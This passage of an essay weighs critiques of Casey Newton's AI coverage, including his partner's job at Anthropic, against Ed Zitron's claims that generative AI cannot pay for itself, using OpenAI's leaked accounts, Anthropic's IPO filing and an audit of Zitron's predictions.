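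Marx cites the January 2024 Hard Fork interview in which Newton regretted his open mind about crypto, but the interview was hardly soft and seems to count against the charge. Disconnect recounts that Newton told Chris Dixon, a prominent crypto investor, that almost everything he had written was irrelevant or about things on which people "lost a whole lot of money".

Marx's main point is that Newton learned too late from crypto and then repeated the mistake with AI. In 2021, Newton wondered whether crypto's skeptics had simply reached an age at which they no longer wanted to understand new technology. When Marx raised the press's gentle treatment of Uber, Newton replied that business journalism had not historically begun by asking "why is this bad and how can I prove it?" These remarks are good evidence that he gives new technologies the benefit of the doubt, but they don't show that he does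 so to protect his access. The crypto precedent also proves little about AI, which has turned out to be far more capable than its skeptics expected.

Newton has also written columns critical of the AI companies. He called OpenAI's first agent, Operator, "promising but frustrating" in Platformer, and in his Deep Research review he said Operator had struggled with even basic tasks. His author page at Platformer, *Casey Newton*, lists a later column on an OpenAI product launch "with safety questions still swirling".

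The first episode of *Machine Gods* covered misbehaving AI agents and the government's response, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), and the fired OpenAI researchers told their side of the story on the second. By contrast, *All-In*, a podcast hosted by four venture capitalists, titled an episode "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" after researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone. One host suggested that Coxon was part of an effort to sink the industry. "Captured" is the wrong word for Newton's program if it describes programs like *All-In*.

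### Newton's tie to Anthropic

Newton has a personal conflict of interest, separate from his access to the AI companies. According to Platformer's ethics policy, his boyfriend began work as a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025. He found the job independently of Newton, and Anthropic didn't know about the relationship when he applied. The couple became engaged in February 2026, and Newton updated the policy that month. They live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. The policy says that the fiancé will not give Newton confidential information or act as a source, and that his work lies outside Newton's core focus on product and policy.

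Newton also promises to disclose the relationship to readers. He emails the disclosure to every new subscriber and links to it on Platformer's home page and in every edition. Any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry is supposed to have a link at the top, even if it never mentions Anthropic. The Deep Research review, published within about a month of his boyfriend starting at the company, opens with this notice, as does the farewell to Hard Fork. The policy also bars gifts of more than minimal value, advertising from companies that Platformer covers, and paid consulting or speaking for them. Newton owns no individual stocks.

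Newton discloses more than many readers would think to ask for, but readers still can't tell from a disclosure how careful to be, or see the stories a reporter decided not to pursue. Newton lists his own stock options in Vox Media, his former employer, but doesn't say whether his fiancé owns shares in Anthropic. Even if his fiancé owns none, Newton lives with someone who depends on Anthropic for his salary.

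The usual stronger remedy is recusal, which would mean leaving coverage of Anthropic to another writer. Platformer's policy doesn't require this, and it would be hard to do properly, since news about OpenAI or Google also affects Anthropic's prospects.

The relationship gives Newton an interest in Anthropic's success, but that isn't evidence that he has acted on it. His praise for Deep Research helped one of Anthropic's main rivals. The article built on Anthropic's data is harder to defend, because it appeared about two months after his boyfriend joined the company. Nothing indicates that the job was connected to the exclusive. But an editor worried about appearances would have had good reason to turn it down, or at least to ask outside researchers what conclusions the data could support.

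### Newton's answers and Zitron's clients

Newton thinks critics such as Zitron should talk to the people who build the technology. Zitron quotes this advice in "Reality Check" and asks what those people could possibly say about OpenAI's losses. An engineer can correct a critic's mistakes about what a model does, but may know little about whether the company can cover its costs, and has reasons to be hopeful. Insiders, such as the fired researchers on Machine Gods, also supply some of the most damaging information about the laboratories. A reporter who refused to deal with AI companies' employees would miss much of it.

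Newton's desire to stay close to these people has led him back to X, Elon Musk's social network, which he had left three years earlier. When he announced in October 2026 that he would start posting there again, he compared the experience to working inside a portable toilet but said it had become important to engage with the "AI crowd" there. Bode (2026), in *Casey Newton And John Gruber Slink Back To Elon Musk’s Right-Wing Propaganda Machine*, called him the heir to Kara Swisher's "access journalism" and suspected that he really wanted engagement and a more receptive audience. Newton's explanation implies that he will sacrifice some principle to be near AI enthusiasts, though it doesn't show that his columns will become kinder.

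His other defense is that Hard Fork questioned executives about safety from the beginning. This answers the charge that its hosts merely promoted products, but it is less persuasive as proof that they were tough on their guests, because AI companies are often willing to discuss safety. Levy said the laboratories are "involved in something pretty scary" and that letting a journalist in serves their interests. Questions about copyright, working conditions or losses would better test whether the hosts were willing to annoy their guests.

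The NPR partnership could have revived the argument, since the network promoted the show's access to technology leaders. But Flynn and Fischer treated it as media business news, and the newsroomamerica.com report on the launch mostly summarized the hosts' own post. In that post, Newton and Roose said that the views of both AI skeptics and accelerationists reflect self-interest, which makes it hard for them to object when critics ask about their own interests.

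Zitron has interests too. *Wired*'s October 2025 profile of him, which includes Newton's harsh quote, examined the apparent contradiction between his attacks on the industry and his publicity work for some AI companies, which Longreads also noted. Zitron doesn't hide his profession. In the author's note to his essay attacking OpenAI, Scientific American identified him as the head of a technology and business PR agency, without naming any clients.

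His PR work can't easily explain his criticism, since AI clients would presumably prefer a friendlier publicist, and it may help him recognize a publicity campaign. But the audience for his newsletter and podcast comes to hear that the industry is a con, so he could lose readers if he changed his mind. Newton faces a similar pressure, having written that "the more we talked about AI, the more people listened." Hard Fork might therefore focus on AI to attract listeners rather than in return for favors from the AI companies.

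Roose's tally of seven interviews with three chief executives doesn't show what the hosts asked. Neither Zitron nor Marx gives a count of Hard Fork's guests or says how often the hosts challenged an answer. Someone could use the transcripts to record who appeared, which subjects came up and whether the hosts followed up on evasive replies. Newton's writing in Platformer allows a more direct test. If his relationship has influenced him, his coverage of Anthropic should have become gentler after January 2025 compared with his coverage of OpenAI and Google.

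## The dispute over whether generative AI can pay for itself

Zitron began looking into AI in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and its staff rallied behind him. In an interview for Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, he said the reaction looked like a cult, so he tried to find out what everyone was excited about. He found a machine for generating text and images, and wasn't impressed. By early 2025 he had an economic argument, which goes roughly like this:

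1. The companies that make the models lose billions of dollars a year.
2. Running the models costs more as people use them more, so growth doesn't cure the losses.
3. Few users pay.
4. No product on sale or in sight could justify the capital expenditure on data centers and chips.
5. At some point investors will stop covering the losses, and the boom will collapse.

He adds that reporters who print the companies' forecasts without raising these points mislead their readers.

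The second premise matters most because a company can't become profitable by adding customers if each new one increases its losses. Many young companies lose money and have few paying customers, and some of them become profitable as they grow.

In spring 2025, Zitron wrote that OpenAI had spent $9 billion in 2024 and lost $5 billion. The Information had reported that OpenAI expected the cost of running its models to triple in 2025, to about $6 billion, and ChatGPT subscriptions to bring in about $8 billion. Zitron concluded that running the product would consume 75% of OpenAI's largest source of revenue. But the $6 billion covered all of OpenAI's models, including those that other companies pay separately to use in their own software, and it was about 46% of the $13 billion that OpenAI expected from all its customers.

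Zitron calculated that less than 4% of weekly users were paying, based on 11 million subscribers in September 2024 and 300 million weekly users. He also compared the $55 billion Microsoft had spent on capital expenditure in a year with the $13 billion a year it said it was making from AI.

He also doubted the user counts. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had taken more than a year to grow from 100 million weekly users to 200 million, but then reached 300 million in about three months of 2024. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, gave him a figure of only 247 million visitors in all of November. He considered whether phone app users could make up the difference, but couldn't reconcile the numbers. Luu thinks outside estimates like this are good only for rough comparisons.

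Later figures make it unlikely that OpenAI invented its audience. By early 2026, OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million paid, according to TechSpot. The number of paying users has since passed 100 million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). These are OpenAI's own counts, but paying users also add to its revenue, which more than tripled in 2025. Zitron's third premise remains true, since most people use ChatGPT for free.

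### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Newton's reply, according to Zitron, came on a podcast. Zitron quotes only five words of it, "inference costs are coming down". He answered that OpenAI's inference bill was about to triple, and that its new GPT-4.5 model cost customers $150 for every million tokens it produced. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

If use grows fast enough, Newton can be right that the cost of each token is falling while Zitron is right that a company's total bill is rising. Suppose a company pays $10 to process a million tokens and its customers use 100 million, for a bill of $1,000. If the cost then falls by 80%, to $2 per million, and use grows tenfold, to a billion tokens, the bill doubles to $2,000.

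Neither fact shows whether the company makes money, because that also depends on what it charges. If it charged $15 per million tokens at first and charges $3 now, its revenue has risen from $1,500 to $3,000, and what remains after inference has doubled from $500 to $1,000. If competition has forced the price down to $1.50, it loses $500. In general:

profit = number of requests × (price per request − cost per request) − fixed costs

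Growth deepens the loss if an AI company charges less than it spends to run its models, but if it charges more, enough growth can cover its fixed costs, including training.

Two complications favor Zitron. First, the cost of a request depends on how many tokens the answer takes, and reasoning models use far more of them. If an answer takes five times as many tokens, cutting the token price to a fifth saves nothing. Second, subscribers pay the same monthly fee however many requests they make. Zitron found users of OpenAI's coding tool who had consumed $1,000 to $2,000 worth of computing in a week on a $200-a-month plan. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, an April 2026 critique of his work, responds that an all-you-can-eat restaurant also loses money on its hungriest customers and can still profit from the rest. That is correct, but it doesn't show how many subscribers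 are such heavy users.

In *Is the “cost of inference” going up or down?*, the blogger David Crespo compares inference to televisions. A television of a given quality gets cheaper every year, yet households spend more on televisions because they buy better ones and more of them. Nobody describes this as a rise in the cost of televisions. Crespo points out that Zitron accepts most of the facts, having written that old models had become cheaper while new ones cost about the same. If AI companies earn a margin on each sale, a bigger total inference bill is good for them because it means they are selling more.

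Training costs are harder to include in the comparison because a laboratory must keep developing new models to keep its customers. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference for GPT-5 (including free users), $1 billion on staff and $0.5 billion on sales and marketing. According to The Argument's summary of the result, OpenAI made money by running GPT-5 but replaced it before earning back its development cost.

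### OpenAI's leaked accounts

For a long time nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its customers covered the cost of serving them. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that the company was "profitable on inference". Zitron replied in the Where's Your Ed At article *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* that there was no evidence of this in the available numbers. On a podcast that November, he said inference alone cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue.

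Someone then leaked OpenAI's audited accounts to Zitron. In June 2026, he published the main figures, which the *Financial Times* had verified, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue (serving customers) | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
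| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

This was an important scoop, and it showed that Zitron had underestimated OpenAI's 2024 spending, which was $12.5 billion rather than $9 billion. But the eightfold rise in his headline is misleading because it compares net losses. The net loss for 2025, the year OpenAI became a for-profit company, includes a $41.55 billion accounting charge mostly unrelated to running the business. The operating loss grew about 2.4 times while revenue grew 3.5 times.

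The accounts also contradict Zitron's claim that inference costs two or three times as much as OpenAI's revenue. Garrison Lovely, a journalist with a book about the AI industry, calculated in Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* that OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, rose from 28% to 43% in 2025. Serving customers therefore cost 57% of revenue that year.

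Several of Lovely's readers suspected that OpenAI had hidden inference costs under marketing. They had some reason to, since cost of revenue and marketing together came to $13.23 billion, slightly more than revenue. But according to the leaked documents, OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing that year, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and only $527 million under sales and marketing. Even if all of the $527 million was for inference, the margin would fall to about 39%. Other suppliers' bills could lower it further, but even counting the entire marketing budget as inference would bring OpenAI roughly to break-even, still far from Zitron's claim.

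According to Lovely, Zitron answers that training belongs in the cost of serving customers, because a laboratory that stopped training would soon lose them. This is a good argument about the business, and with training included, OpenAI spent about $2 for every dollar it took in. But it doesn't support Zitron's earlier claim about customers. A company can outgrow high training costs if its revenue rises faster. OpenAI's research and development spending fell from $2.11 per dollar of revenue in 2024 to $1.47 in 2025, though nobody knows how long competition will keep training costs rising.

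### The forecasts Zitron ridiculed

In 2025, Zitron also mocked OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue forecasts. Anthropic has since filed for a stock market listing, which made much of its financial record public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) covers its 2025 revenue, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) the first nine months of 2026.

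| Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue in 2025: $13 billion | $13.07 billion | Zitron |
| OpenAI revenue in 2026: $29 billion | About $16.7 billion in the second and third quarters | 凤凰网 |
| SoftBank to buy $3 billion of OpenAI products a year | $867 million in 2025 | Zitron |
| Anthropic revenue in 2025: $2.2 billion | Nearly $4.6 billion | PYMNTS |
| Anthropic revenue in 2027: $12 billion, or $34.5 billion in a higher estimate | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | MarketWatch |

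OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September 2026. At that pace, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion. Adding the two quarters in the table gives just over $29 billion, not counting the first quarter.

Zitron correctly predicted that purchases by SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, would fall well short. But he also thought OpenAI needed those purchases to reach its target, and OpenAI reached it anyway. Readers who trusted the forecasts got a better idea of future revenue than those who believed him.

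OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion. OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). By that measure, it lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. The ratio is improving quickly, but Zitron's first premise still holds for OpenAI.

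Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that the company took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Zitron had ridiculed its plan to stop burning cash in 2027. Anthropic earned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter of the past seven, and then lost $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing contracts and a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

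Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales figures are not directly comparable. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic counts the full price of some sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales. The difference has already caused confusion. Landymore notes that OpenAI's $50 billion was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier. Axios reported that OpenAI had reached the higher figure by counting partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. This explanation makes the mistake less suspicious, but investors still had reason to be annoyed.

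### Zitron's record as a forecaster

Luu has tried to check Zitron's predictions more systematically. To avoid choosing only embarrassing ones, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without specifying whether they should be right or wrong, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu then removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that were untestable, or that were almost certain to come true.

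The remaining predictions did badly. Zitron said that Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. He suggested that the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue rose 22% the following year, to $201 billion.

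Luu gave Zitron the benefit of the doubt at least once. A Reddit user had said Zitron wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Luu read the original post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu left the prediction out of the scoring because it was nearly certain to come true.

Luu also cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who checked Zitron's arithmetic. Zitron had added up Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue, got $3.6 billion, and suggested that something was wrong with the company's claims. Lee found that Zitron's spreadsheet skipped the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, and treated two months in the autumn as one. The prospectus later gave a figure of nearly $4.6 billion.

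The audit has limits. Its examples come from a chatbot's list rather than a random sample, and Luu plainly despises Zitron's reasoning and expects the post to contain errors. But the examples are specific enough to check, and they include predictions that Zitron made with great confidence.

According to The Argument, his case has changed. In 2024, he argued that businesses weren't using AI much and that the models wouldn't improve enough to change that, which was a reasonable bet at the time. By 2026, when many businesses were paying for AI, he was suggesting that AI companies were lying about their revenue. He admitted that he had no proof but said he "would bet" that OpenAI counted free usage as income. He also asked how Anthropic's monthly revenue could have grown from $700 million in December 2025 to as much as $2.5 billion in April 2026.

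Later documents largely dispel both suspicions. The audited accounts that Zitron himself published put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, almost exactly the forecast. Anthropic reported revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, an average of almost $3.9 billion a month, so the April figure looks plausible.

The Argument also sketches a better case against the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have to replace their models before those models have repaid their costs, and the race could bankrupt the loser or both companies. Coding alone probably can't justify all the planned data centers if the models stop improving. The Argument says Zitron can't make this case properly because he refuses to accept that anyone makes money from the models. He also complains that the companies are building too much and that much of the building isn't happening, though a smaller build-out would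 reduce the losses he predicts.

Zitron has conceded that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". He stood by his prediction but proposed to describe what the bursting of the bubble would involve instead of when it would happen. According to Luu, he has since made fewer dated predictions and more open-ended ones. This is sensible, because the date of a crash is notoriously hard to forecast, but it also means that no amount of growth can prove him wrong.

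### Newton's railroad comparison

Newton now agrees that there is a bubble. In his 2026 Platformer article *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is*, he advised readers to "Think railroads, not crypto". He expects AI to transform commerce as the railroads did, though overbuilding and speculation may again cause crashes. On Hard Fork, he added that even the biggest companies lacked the resources to meet demand for AI.

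The railroad comparison supports much of the critics' case. In The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), Paul Kedrosky calls railroads "a very good idea" but still counts them as a bubble. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* describes a more recent example, the fiber-optic cables of the 1990s. The companies that laid them went bankrupt, but the cables became the backbone of today's internet and were cheap to use because investors had already lost the money. Newton's 2024 definition of "real" AI included a large and profitable industry. Railroads were a large industry, but not a profitable one for many of their investors.

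The comparison may also be too favorable to AI. Naked Capitalism's *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (2025), which supports Zitron, points out that a railroad is expensive to build but costs very little to run for each additional customer, whereas every AI request uses computing power. It also claims that inference costs far exceed training costs, but this doesn't match OpenAI's accounts. Still, the difference from railroads is real, and it makes AI companies more dependent on the prices they can charge.

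In *What sort of AI bubble are we in*, Karpf accepts that AI is more like railroads than crypto but thinks Newton and Roose misread the demand. One of Karpf's students had Claude build a study guide with flash cards for a biology exam. The student paid $20 a month and had no idea how much computing the project used, but he would have written the cards himself if it had cost him $500. Karpf concludes that users pay for "practically none" of the computing they consume, so a shortage of data centers doesn't show that the data centers will pay off.

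He is right that demand at a subsidized price doesn't reliably predict demand at full price, but "practically none" is wrong. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its computing costs, and OpenAI's margin was positive even in 2025. His argument is stronger for some customers, such as heavy subscribers and startups that buy AI with their investors' money. The startups' demand could vanish along with their funding.

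The remaining disagreement is about how much lasting value generative AI has compared with the money companies have borrowed and promised. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* quotes Zitron telling *Vanity Fair* that without the "insane financialization", LLMs are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. Anthropic alone took in more than that in nine months, though Zitron could reply that much of the money came from the financialization he wants to exclude.

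Anthropic's spending commitments make even that revenue look less comfortable. At the end of September, it had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports annualized revenue of $81 billion, so the payments due within a year would take about 86% of a year's sales at the current rate. Tully found that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 70% of its largest contracts by value, and the company warned investors that its revenue might not "continue to grow at all". If growth stopped, shareholders could lose heavily even while customers kept using Claude every day.
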